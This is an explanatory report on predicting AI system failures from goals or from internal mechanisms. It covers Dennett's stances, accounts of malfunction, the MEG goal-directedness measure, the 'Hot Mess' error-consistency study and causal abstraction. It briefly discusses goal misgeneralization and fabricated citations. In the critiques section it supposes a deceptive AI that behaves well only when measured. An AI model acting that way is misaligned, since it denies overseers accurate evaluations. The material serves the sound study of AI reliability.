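# Predicting how AI systems behave when they malfunction: from goals or from mechanisms

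## Ways of predicting a machine, and what counts as a malfunction

People who build, use or regulate an AI system need to predict what it will do, including when something in it breaks. They can reason from the goal the system seems to have. For example, a route planner looks for short routes, so it will probably send the driver left if that way is shorter. They can also reason from how the system's parts work. When the system is working normally, the two methods mostly give the same answer, and people use whichever is easier. The choice of method matters when the system receives strange inputs, loses a component or reads a damaged number from memory, because the answers can then differ.

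### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move.

A forecaster taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. In principle, one could trace the electrical energy through the whole computer until it prints a reply, though Dennett called the exercise "pointless and herculean". A forecaster taking the design stance ignores the physical details, reads the program or wiring diagram, and assumes that every part does its job, whether the parts are transistors, multipliers or whole routines for generating strategies. A forecaster taking the intentional stance lists the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules of chess) and its information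 about the board, then predicts that it will make the most rational move given all of these.

The intentional stance requires the most assumptions. The machine must work as its designers intended, and its design must be close enough to optimal that it actually makes the best move. People accept these assumptions because predicting the machine from the other stances is often hopeless. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

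It is "from this stance alone", Dennett wrote of the physical stance, "that we can predict the malfunction of systems". The design stance assumes that nothing breaks, and the intentional stance inherits that assumption. He allowed one exception. If a manufacturer designs a product to fail after a certain time, anyone who knows the design can predict the failure, because failing is then part of how the product is meant to work. So he assigned the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner and the physical stance to the repairman.

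Read strictly, this claim covers only predictions that a part will fail, and when. Those do require physics, since knowing a chess computer's goals won't reveal that water has got into its cabinet. Predicting what the machine does afterwards is a separate problem, and Dennett's account leaves the intentional stance some room there, because the information a forecaster may ascribe to the computer includes misinformation. Suppose a memory fault shifts a bishop by one square in the computer's record of the board and changes nothing else. An opponent who knows of the error can still predict the next move by asking what would be best if the bishop really stood there. If the fault instead hits the routine that compares moves, there may be no set of goals and beliefs that makes sense of the play.

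Dennett noted that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what the person knew or how much they wanted something, and only later doubt their rationality. Someone who treats a broken machine this way can nearly always find a belief that fits the blunder after the fact, so a fair test of this approach has to specify the machine's goals and information in advance.

### From three stances to two kinds of model

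*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of the same idea, uses two kinds of description where Dennett uses three stances. Mechanistic descriptions explain a system's behaviour by its internal state, and intentional descriptions explain it by goals and beliefs. Both concern the same observable behaviour, and the observer may choose between them. Following this division, a goal-level model is a forecast based on the assumption that the system picks actions suited to a goal, given what it takes to be true. This is Dennett's intentional stance. A mechanistic model is a forecast derived from the system's parts and how they affect one another. The physical stance is mechanistic in this sense, but the design stance is only partly so, because it assumes that the parts work as intended.

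The circuit diagram of a neural network, in which researchers trace how some internal quantities drive others, is important for AI but hard to classify. It leaves out voltages and silicon, so it is not physics. It also need not specify what any part is for, and Dennett did not count a diagram without functions as a design. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), where XAI is short for explainable AI, defends work at this middle level on the ground that the organisation of the components fixes the system's abilities, provided that the hardware computes correctly. With an accurate diagram, a researcher can often follow the remaining connections to work out what happens when a component disappears. But the diagram does not show when a memory chip is about to fail. It is also hard to know how far anyone can rely on the diagram outside the conditions under which researchers drew it.

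Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) offers an explanation of why we should expect goal-level and mechanistic models to disagree mainly when things go wrong. The task shapes the behaviour of a well-adapted system, so an economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how its prices will change after a new sales tax, with hardly any idea of how the firm makes decisions. Different mechanisms can do the same job, as in weight-driven and battery-driven clocks, so normal operation reveals little about the mechanism. A bridge in everyday use is just a level surface for vehicles, and the properties of its materials become apparent only when it is overloaded. Similarly, if an electric motor reverses on command, an observer learns only what its users want from it until the commands come too fast and expose its electrical and mechanical limits.

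A long record of good behaviour therefore cannot show which kind of model describes a system better, since both kinds predict it. Overloads and faults can help, but Simon noted that a taxing environment reveals only the aspects of the internal structure that limited performance. When a bridge is overloaded, for example, an engineer learns about its weakest member. Under some extreme conditions, every model above the level of physics becomes useless. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's later writing, gives the example of a computer submerged in liquid helium, where knowledge of its design no longer yields accurate predictions.

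### Networks whose parts nobody designed

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and their makers write much less of what goes on inside them than the programmers of Dennett's chess computer did. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its weights are stored numbers that determine how strongly each quantity in the calculation affects the next, and a large network has billions of them. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each working on the output of earlier ones.

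Training sets the network's weights. A program starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a common variant, the program scores the network's output with a reward and adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

The language models behind chatbots handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. Their layers typically contain attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a sentence about Anna and her keys, one head might carry information from "Anna" to "her". An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model's output triggers an action,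 the result comes back as new text, and the model continues from there.

Nobody decided in advance what a given attention head is for. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay from 2024, takes this as a reason to favour the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, over the design stance. Developers train the network to find its own solution, and facts about layers and graphics cards hardly help someone get a useful answer from it. A reader of the essay objected that language models still had "shocking gaps" in understanding, such as fabricated facts, and that predictions from the intentional stance fail there. GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, but later models still fabricate facts, and fabrication is a useful test of what "malfunction" means.

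### Function by design, by training and by deployment

Whether an event is a malfunction depends on what the thing ought to have done, and someone or something has to set that standard. For a screwdriver, the designer sets it. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguished dysfunction, when an object fails to do its job, from misfunction, when it can do the job but also has unwanted side effects. They argued that software cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer writing a program to compute factorials types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign. The right answer for 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, but if the program returns 1 for an input of zero, as theirs does, it now gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The computer has followed its instructions correctly, but the instructions were wrong. On this view, the error is in the design, and only the physical machine can break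 down. Dewhurst's *Mechanistic miscomputation* similarly argues that a computing mechanism in good physical order does not miscompute merely because a programmer made a mistake.

De Haas and Houkes (2025) objected in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this argument credits engineers with control over software that they lack. No technique reliably locates every fault in a complex program, and many other people are involved between writing the code and running it. Performance can therefore get worse without any hardware failure or design error. They were writing about software in general, but their objection seems even stronger for a neural network, because its faults are not coding errors, such as a mistyped plus sign, that someone could find.

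A part's history can also determine what it ought to do. On a standard account in the philosophy of biology, a pattern of activity in a frog's brain has the function of signalling flies if doing so helped the frog's ancestors to multiply, and a part malfunctions when it cannot do what evolution selected it for. Training resembles selection because it favours whatever lowers the error, so perhaps a component of a network has the function for which training favoured it. One speaker in the *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* resists this approach with the example of a "swamp heart", which pumps but has no evolutionary history. It would be odd to deny that such a heart has a function, or that it could fail. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects more narrowly that the biological theory gained its credibility from animals selected for feeding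 and fleeing, and loses its force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. He is mainly concerned with what a network's states mean, but his objection also applies to failure, because what training rewards can differ from what people want from a system.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes to define functions by present use rather than etiologically, meaning by causal history. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to X, even if nobody knows the component exists. The abstract compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form fracture-resistant plates. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because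 it helped the concrete serve its purpose. On this account, a network component malfunctions when it stops making its characteristic contribution, whatever its training history.

The practical argument for this account is that people who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict and repair failures in present use. Its drawback is that a component's function depends on who is using the model. If one company uses a model to check facts and another uses the same model to write fiction, the same attention head may be failing for one company and working well for the other.

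The same behaviour can count as a malfunction on one account but not on another. Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, and a lawyer who asks for a precedent on an obscure point gets a well-formed citation to a case that does not exist. This is plainly a malfunction if the standard is what the chatbot is deployed to do. It may not be one if the standard is training to predict the next token, because a citation of that form is a likely continuation of the text. It would be one under a later round of training that rewarded only answers that graders had checked, so it also matters which round of training one means. If the standard is design, the answer may depend on what the provider promised. A provider that promised 95% accuracy and delivers 96% has kept its promise, even though the chatbot invented this case.

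Regulators face the same ambiguity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, treats a malfunction as any function "not performing as intended" or a failure to maintain the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The invented case would count as a malfunction under the first criterion but might not under the second. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes an expert assessment that uses the term more broadly. Its "risks from malfunctions" include fabricated information, flawed code, and loss of control, the last of which could happen even with every component working properly.

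The simplest approach is to use "malfunction" for any failure of a system or part to do what people designed, trained or deployed it to do, and to name the standard in each case. The standard used to judge an outcome may not be the right goal to use in predicting it. For example, the invented citation is most naturally judged a failure by what the system was deployed to do. But a forecaster who used that purpose as the goal in a goal-level model would have wrongly predicted a real case or an admission of ignorance, while one who used "produce plausible text" would have predicted the fabrication.

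### Where faults strike

Faults also differ in where they begin, and so in how much of the system they leave intact.

| Where the fault begins | Example | What still works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A driving system that learned on dry roads meets snow | The whole network |
| Internal parts | An engineer deletes an attention head | The other parts, with unchanged weights |
| Stored numbers and arithmetic | A 0 in memory turns into a 1 and alters a weight, or a chip multiplies wrongly | The program and usually almost all the weights |
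| Serving software | The program that runs the model for its users mixes up two requests | The weights and the hardware |
| Outside tools | A search engine returns an outdated page to an agent | The network and the software around it |

Researchers call the snow case a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs the system now receives differ from those in training. The new inputs are called out-of-distribution. Ablation is deliberately disabling or replacing part of a network's computation to see what changes. A bit flip is a change to one stored binary digit.

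These categories overlap. A bit flip in a weight also changes an internal part, and a corrupted entry in an agent's notes reaches the network as an input. Even so, where a fault begins gives a first guess about which way of predicting the system will still work. An outdated search result resembles the misplaced bishop in that the agent now has false information, and a forecaster who knows what is false may still predict the agent's behavior by assuming it acts sensibly on that information. That assumption is less safe when a weight is damaged, since the damage may affect whatever part of the network chooses actions.

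A third way to predict failures is to ignore both goals and parts and extrapolate from past error rates. If a chatbot has botched 30 of its last 10,000 requests, a forecaster would expect about 3 failures in the next 1,000. Dennett mentioned something similar in passing. An asylum attendant who has given up on predicting a patient from beliefs and desires may still know, from long observation, how that patient responds. Extrapolation needs no theory and is hard to improve on while conditions stay the same. However, it predicts how often failures will happen with little indication of what they will look like, and it is unreliable for rare faults. Even after 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, because a system with that rate would still complete 1,000 trials without failing about one time in twenty (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). If a kind of fault has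 never happened, there is no rate to extrapolate, so the forecaster has to reason from goals or from parts.

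## How a forecast from goals is made and scored

Forecasts are easier to grade when they are given as probabilities. Suppose an opponent predicts that a chess computer will take the queen. One move reveals little about whether goals are a good basis for prediction. But if the opponent gives the capture a 70% chance, and gives every later move a probability, we can total the scores and compare them with a rival forecaster's, before and after a fault.

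### From a goal to probabilities

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a procedure of this kind. Its running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

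The forecaster first proposes a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For the mouse, getting cheese is worth +1 and not getting it is worth −1. The forecaster must also decide which moves the mouse can make and what it knows, because a mouse that can't smell behaves differently even with the same goal.

The next step is to allow for mistakes. If a forecaster assumes the mouse always makes the best move, wrong turns have zero probability, and a single one refutes the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of success the mouse could have, from always finding the cheese to always missing it. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would produce it. They use this principle, called maximum entropy (entropy is a measure of randomness), to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.

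These assumptions imply that the probability of each move is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the average utility that follows from the move and β represents competence. With β = 0, the mouse moves at random. As β grows, it picks the better move more reliably, and with a negative β it tends to pick the worse one. For a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting value is β = ln 2. Then e^β is 2 and e^(−β) is ½, so the probability of moving towards the cheese is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. In tasks with several moves in a row, the value of a move depends on what the mouse does later, so the algorithm works backwards from the last move.

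Finally, the forecaster compares these probabilities with what the mouse does. The score for each move is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave it. This is 0 for a move forecast with certainty, and more negative the more surprising the move. Subtracting the score of someone who treats all moves as equally likely gives the improvement over chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the average improvement at the best-fitting level of competence:

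MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln P(move made, given β) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)]

For a task with several decisions, one adds up the terms for each decision before averaging.

For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the forecast's average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A coin-toss forecast would score ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that never misses has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. Log scores add up across moves, so over 20 moves with 16 successes, the forecast gives the actual sequence about 47 times the probability that coin tossing would.

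Doubling the value of the cheese leaves MEG unchanged, because a β half as large then produces the same behaviour. MEG is zero if the mouse moves at random or if its moves don't affect whether it gets the cheese. The maximum MEG rises with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 5 could be high for a short task but low for a long one.

### The same mouse after a fault

The mouse in this example is healthy. The calculation below, which does not come from MacDermott and colleagues, gives it a fault. Suppose a forecaster has watched the healthy mouse and expects it to move towards the cheese 80% of the time. A fault then reverses its sense of smell, so it moves towards the cheese only 20% of the time. The old forecast now scores 0.2 × ln 0.8 + 0.8 × ln 0.2 ≈ −1.33 on average, 0.64 worse than a coin-toss forecast. If the fault instead makes the mouse move at random, the old forecast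 scores about 0.22 worse than a coin-toss forecast.

| Condition of the mouse | Reaches the cheese | Score of the old forecast, relative to chance | MEG, refitted to the new behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Smell reversed | 20% | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | −0.22 | 0 |

The mouse with the reversed sense of smell has the same MEG as the healthy one. The best-fitting β is now −ln 2, which describes a mouse that avoids cheese as consistently as it used to find it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure treats consistent avoidance and pursuit as equally goal-directed, since neither is likely to be an accident. They also suggest a variant that gives a negative score to any behaviour that does worse than chance, which would flag the reversal, but only after someone had observed it.

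A high MEG in a broken system shows that some goal and level of competence describe what it now does, but not that anyone could have predicted this behaviour from a goal chosen before the fault. A fair test therefore has to fix the level of competence in advance, as well as the goal and the information.

A forecaster who knows about the fault can still do well under that rule. Someone who learns that the mouse's sense of smell is reversed, and assumes that it still wants cheese and is as competent as before, will predict an 80% chance that it moves away from the cheese. That forecast scores 0.19 from the first move. It keeps the mouse's goal the same and changes only the mouse's information, as with the misplaced bishop in the chess computer's record of the board.

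Even a slight suspicion that the mouse's sense of smell is reversed helps the forecaster. A forecaster who gives this a 10% chance in advance will predict a move towards the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Compared with a forecast of 0.8, this makes the average score about 0.01 worse per move if the mouse is healthy, and about 0.2 better per move if it isn't. If the mouse then moves away from the cheese in four of its first five trials, these moves are 64 times as likely with a reversed sense of smell as with a healthy one, and the forecaster should raise the probability of reversed smell from 10% to 88%.

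But the behaviour in the table would be the same whether the mouse wants cheese but smells it on the wrong side, or smells correctly but dislikes cheese. To tell which is true, an experimenter could put the cheese behind glass, where the mouse can see it but not smell it. An MEG of zero is also ambiguous. A mouse that wants cheese but has lost its sense of smell has no reason to prefer either direction, so it moves at random, like a mouse that no longer cares about cheese.

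Observing the healthy mouse for longer wouldn't have helped much either, because it never had to act on reversed smells. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied a general form of this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assumed that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derived theoretical limits on how well its past behaviour alone can predict what it will do in new environments.

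### A language model and a useless key

A real system's competence varies with the task, while the mouse's is fixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the language model GPT-OSS-20B could walk through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model could see the whole grid. A search algorithm computed the optimal moves for comparison. The model's share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and more cluttered. Reflecting or rotating a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

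A forecaster who fitted the model's competence on small open grids would therefore overestimate it in large mazes. Arghal and colleagues warn against concluding from repeated failure that a system lacks a goal, when it may only lack the ability. This matters for malfunctions because a fault can reduce ability without changing the goal. In the formula, β would shrink towards zero while U stayed the same.

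They also tested whether something that only looks like a goal would distract the model. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal square, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

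The wrong moves seem to go towards the key more often than chance would explain. The formula for the mouse treats errors as random slips around one goal, so it would miss this pattern. A forecaster could do better by adding a small utility for keys and testing the revised goal on new grids. Whether the model "wants" keys is a question of how to describe its goal, and some philosophers doubt that such questions have an objective answer.

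### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that adding a condition to the description of a goal gives a slightly different goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse that comes for a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may or may not still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. It might even be looking for something yellow, with no notion of cheese.

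The score also depends on the choice of mathematical model. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Moving at random then works as well as any other strategy for reaching the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how the observer sets up the outcomes. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

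MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, describing MEG as highly dependent on the choice of variables. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, any fixed pattern of behaviour gets the maximum score, because one can always propose the goal of doing exactly what the system did. For the same reason, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on how goals relate to internal workings, lists a restricted space of candidate goals among the conditions for an account of this kind. Without that restriction, some goal will fit any behaviour, so attributing a goal to a system doesn't help predict what it will do.

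Once the observer has fixed the variables and the candidate goals, though, predictive score can rank the descriptions. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a windy 4 × 10 grid beside a cliff to reach a target of either one square or four. They scored how well the stated goal predicted the best possible behaviour for each target. The goal scored 37.8 with one target square but only 18.9 with four, because many more ways of behaving would reach the larger target. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour in the four-square version, the score rose to 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so "reach the nearest squares" described its behaviour better than "reach any of the four".

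Two people can describe the agent's goal in different detail, but their freedom is limited because at most one description can give the better forecast. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures this way, as tools with stated assumptions, but they object to treating the result as a fact about what is inside the system.

The reply has a weakness that matters for malfunctions, because predictive score ranks two descriptions only if they predict different behaviour in the conditions tested. "This cheese" and "any cheese" score the same in a grid with one piece. The description that predicts better under normal conditions can also predict worse after a change. In the cliff experiment, the reward covered all four squares. If something blocked the nearest ones and the agent planned a new route from its reward, it would head for the others, as only the broad description implies. MacDermott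 and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the conditions a system meets, and that a goal which fits those conditions may be spurious. The same problem underlies goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal on new inputs.

### Measuring whether failures are consistent

MEG has mostly been used in small simulated worlds, because calculating it means running many alternative behaviours in the system's environment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure on large language models to investigate whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

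Their method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance

and the share of the total error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of 0. At the other extreme, 1 means that the average answer is correct and all the error is scatter.

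Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about how the model would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten different sets and collecting three answers with each.

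In every setting, the variance share rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only reflect difficulty, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. Allowing a model more reasoning had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced the variance share, as statistical theory predicts.

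The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But these networks ran without random sampling, from 4,096 starting points, so their variance measures the spread between different problems, whereas the variance in the language-model experiments measures the spread between attempts at the same problem.

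### Criticisms and replies

The study drew several critical essays within weeks. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that "incoherence" suggests muddled reasoning, while the study measured only a ratio. That ratio can be high for a model that almost never fails, if its few errors are inconsistent, and is zero for a broken model that always gives the same answer. RobertM also argued that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most of the experiments, and that the results don't support conclusions about superintelligent systems.

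In the comments on RobertM's essay, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post, which now uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They stood by their finding about the effect of longer reasoning, which they call their most robust.

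*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions what this finding reveals about the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long chain could lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts at the same question would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Splitting attempts at the median length doesn't rule this out. The correlation is still useful to a forecaster, because long reasoning suggests that the next attempt may go differently, whatever the cause.

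A commenter on RobertM's essay defended the link to goals, arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and would choose it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence that a system is not of this kind, though the commenter thought this evidence was extremely weak for much more capable AI. RobertM answered that a deceptive system could behave well whenever anyone was measuring it. The test data would then not include its bias, and the ratio would describe only its unintended mistakes.

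### Whether variance shows the absence of a goal

Applying the variance share to the mouse tests this directly. The calculation uses the squared-error version of the measure, the Brier score, which Hägele and colleagues report alongside their main one but do not apply to the mouse. Here (1, 0) represents a correct move and (0, 1) a wrong one. If the mouse succeeds with probability p, its average squared error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so the variance share is p.

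The healthy mouse therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.8, the mouse that moves at random has 0.5, and the mouse with the reversed sense of smell has 0.2. This measure ranks the healthy mouse as the least coherent of the three, although its MEG is the same as the reversed mouse's and the random mouse's MEG is zero. Pure guessing among any number of options also gives exactly 0.5, while a system that pursues the right goal and rarely slips comes close to 1. A system with high error-incoherence can therefore still have a strong goal. Low error-incoherence needn't mean a wrong goal either, since the reversed mouse still wants cheese but fails consistently because of false information.

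This does not explain away the effect of longer reasoning. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, and for a single two-option question, lower accuracy means a lower variance share. But the arithmetic does suggest a more modest reading of the measure. For two-option questions, the variance share across a whole test is the chance that a model would get a question right on a fresh attempt after getting it wrong. The study then shows that failures after long reasoning are more often ones that trying again would fix, which is useful to know whatever one's view about goals.

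Acting randomly can be part of pursuing a goal well. Another commenter on RobertM's essay noted that the best strategy in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to vary one's moves unpredictably. This hardly affects the study's results, because an agent gains nothing by varying its answers to a science question with one correct option. It would matter for an agent that bids in auctions or defends a computer network.

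The amount of variance also depends on what the observer knows. If damp air reversed the mouse's sense of smell, someone who recorded only its successes and failures would see erratic behaviour, but someone with a humidity gauge could predict most of it from the goal of finding cheese. Part of the variance in the language-model study came from changing the worked examples in the prompt, so a forecaster who could see the prompt might have predicted some of it.

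*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an essay by a reader with experience of coding agents, proposes a way to separate three possible causes of an agent's failures. The agent may lose track of an instruction from early in a long task. It may fail to look for information it could have got by asking. Or it may have everything it needs and still choose badly, because training gave it the wrong values. A researcher could take recorded failures, repeat the instruction just before the decision, then give the agent a tool for requesting more information, and see which failures remain. The essay predicts that most inconsistent failures on long tasks come from lost instructions, but it reports no experiment. If repeating the instruction did correct the behaviour, a forecaster could keep the original goal and change only the assumption about what the agent still keeps track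 of.

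## How a forecast from mechanisms is made, and where it stops applying

There are two ways to predict a network's behavior from its parts. One is to copy the network, put the fault into the copy and run it. This gives an exact answer for each case tested, without showing why the network behaves that way. The other is to work out a simplified account of how the parts affect one another and reason from that. Such an account can cover cases that nobody has run, but it may be wrong, and it doesn't apply to some faults.

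### Running a damaged copy

Suppose an engineer knows that a memory fault has changed one weight in a language model from 0.5 to −0.5. She can make the same change in a copy, enter a user's message and read the reply. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random, a step called sampling. If she reproduces those draws and the copy does its arithmetic in the same way, the copy will give the same reply as the damaged original. If she doesn't know the draws, she can still calculate how likely any particular reply is.

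Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every quantity inside a neural network with perfect precision, which is impossible for most complicated systems, such as the weather, a brain or an economy. They add that this access brings little understanding. In one sense we know every causal fact about a network once we have its weights and the rules for combining them, but an explanation in those terms doesn't help anyone grasp the principles behind its behaviour.

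So the engineer learns what the damaged network does with this message, but not why. To find out whether a different wording would change the reply, she has to run the copy again. She usually won't know exactly what broke, either. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits that might flip, so she can only test a sample of the possible faults on a sample of the possible messages. With an agent, she would also have to guess what its tools will return.

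Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to overcome this. Its researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the network, then use that structure to improve a method of estimating the network's behaviour from the learned algorithm itself. They could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure even if no sample had contained one, and train the network to lower that probability. Several parts of this plan are still open research problems.

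### Causal abstraction step by step

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from the others. An intervention changes some of these rules, most simply by holding a variable at a fixed value. Causal abstraction is a formal relation under which a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one for a stated set of interventions.

A toy network invented for this report illustrates what the relation requires. It adds three numbers, a, b and c. It first adds a and b and stores the sum in two internal units, as a + b in one and −(a + b) in the other. It then recovers the sum by halving the difference between the units, and adds c. For inputs 2, 4 and 1, the units hold 6 and −6, half their difference is 6, and the output is 7.

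The detailed model has a variable for each input, each unit and the output. The simple model replaces the two units with a single variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c.

A map between the two models' states matches the pair (s, −s) to S = s. For example, when the units hold 6 and −6, S is 6. A pair such as (0, −6) has no counterpart because no input produces it.

Some interventions on the network also map to interventions on the simple model, and these are the permitted ones. Holding the units at 8 and −8 maps to holding S at 8, and changing an input to the network maps to changing the same input in the simple model.

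Finally, there are two routes from an intervention to a result, and they have to agree. Suppose we run the network on 2, 4 and 1 but hold the units at 8 and −8. The network outputs 9, and its state translates to S = 8 with an output of 9. Alternatively, we can translate the intervention first and run the simple model with S held at 8. That also gives 9. The simple model is an abstraction of the network only if the two routes agree for every permitted intervention. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

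τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

where M is the detailed model, M* is the simple one, and I is an intervention. Solve gives the state that results, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. If a permitted intervention leads to a state that τ can't translate, the condition fails. If an intervention isn't on the permitted list, the condition requires nothing of it.

The equation generalises one that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017 for interventions that hold variables at fixed values. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that change the rule for calculating a variable. Both kinds matter for faults, because a unit stuck at 0 is a variable held at a fixed value, while a damaged weight changes a rule.

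Abstractions can also be stacked. Assembly code, the list of basic instructions a processor carries out, is an abstraction of the bits in a computer's memory, and a program in an ordinary programming language can be an abstraction of the assembly code. If the equation holds at each step, it holds for the whole stack. But a fault appears in the top description only if it has a counterpart at every step, so moving up to a simpler description may leave out some faults and never adds new ones.

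### Testing a simple model by swapping internal states

Two networks can give the same outputs for every input and still work differently inside. Researchers use interchange interventions to check whether a simple model correctly describes how a network works inside. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record some of its internal values. Then they run it on another input, called the base, but overwrite those values with the recorded ones. They make the corresponding swap in the simple model and compare the outputs.

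Suppose the adding network's base input is 2, 4, 1 and its source input is 5, 3, 9. The source run leaves 8 and −8 in the two units. With these values copied into the base run, the network outputs 8 + 1 = 9. The simple model takes S = 8 from the source and also gives 9. Another network might add b and c first and store that sum in its two units. The source run would then leave 12 and −12 in the units, and the swap would produce 2 + 12 = 14, so the simple model's forecast of 9 would be wrong. The swap would reveal a difference that ordinary inputs could not, because both networks give the right total for any input.

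Geiger and colleagues worked through a larger case, in which the task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They built a small network by hand to carry out an obvious algorithm, which compares the shapes in each pair and then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two sources. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

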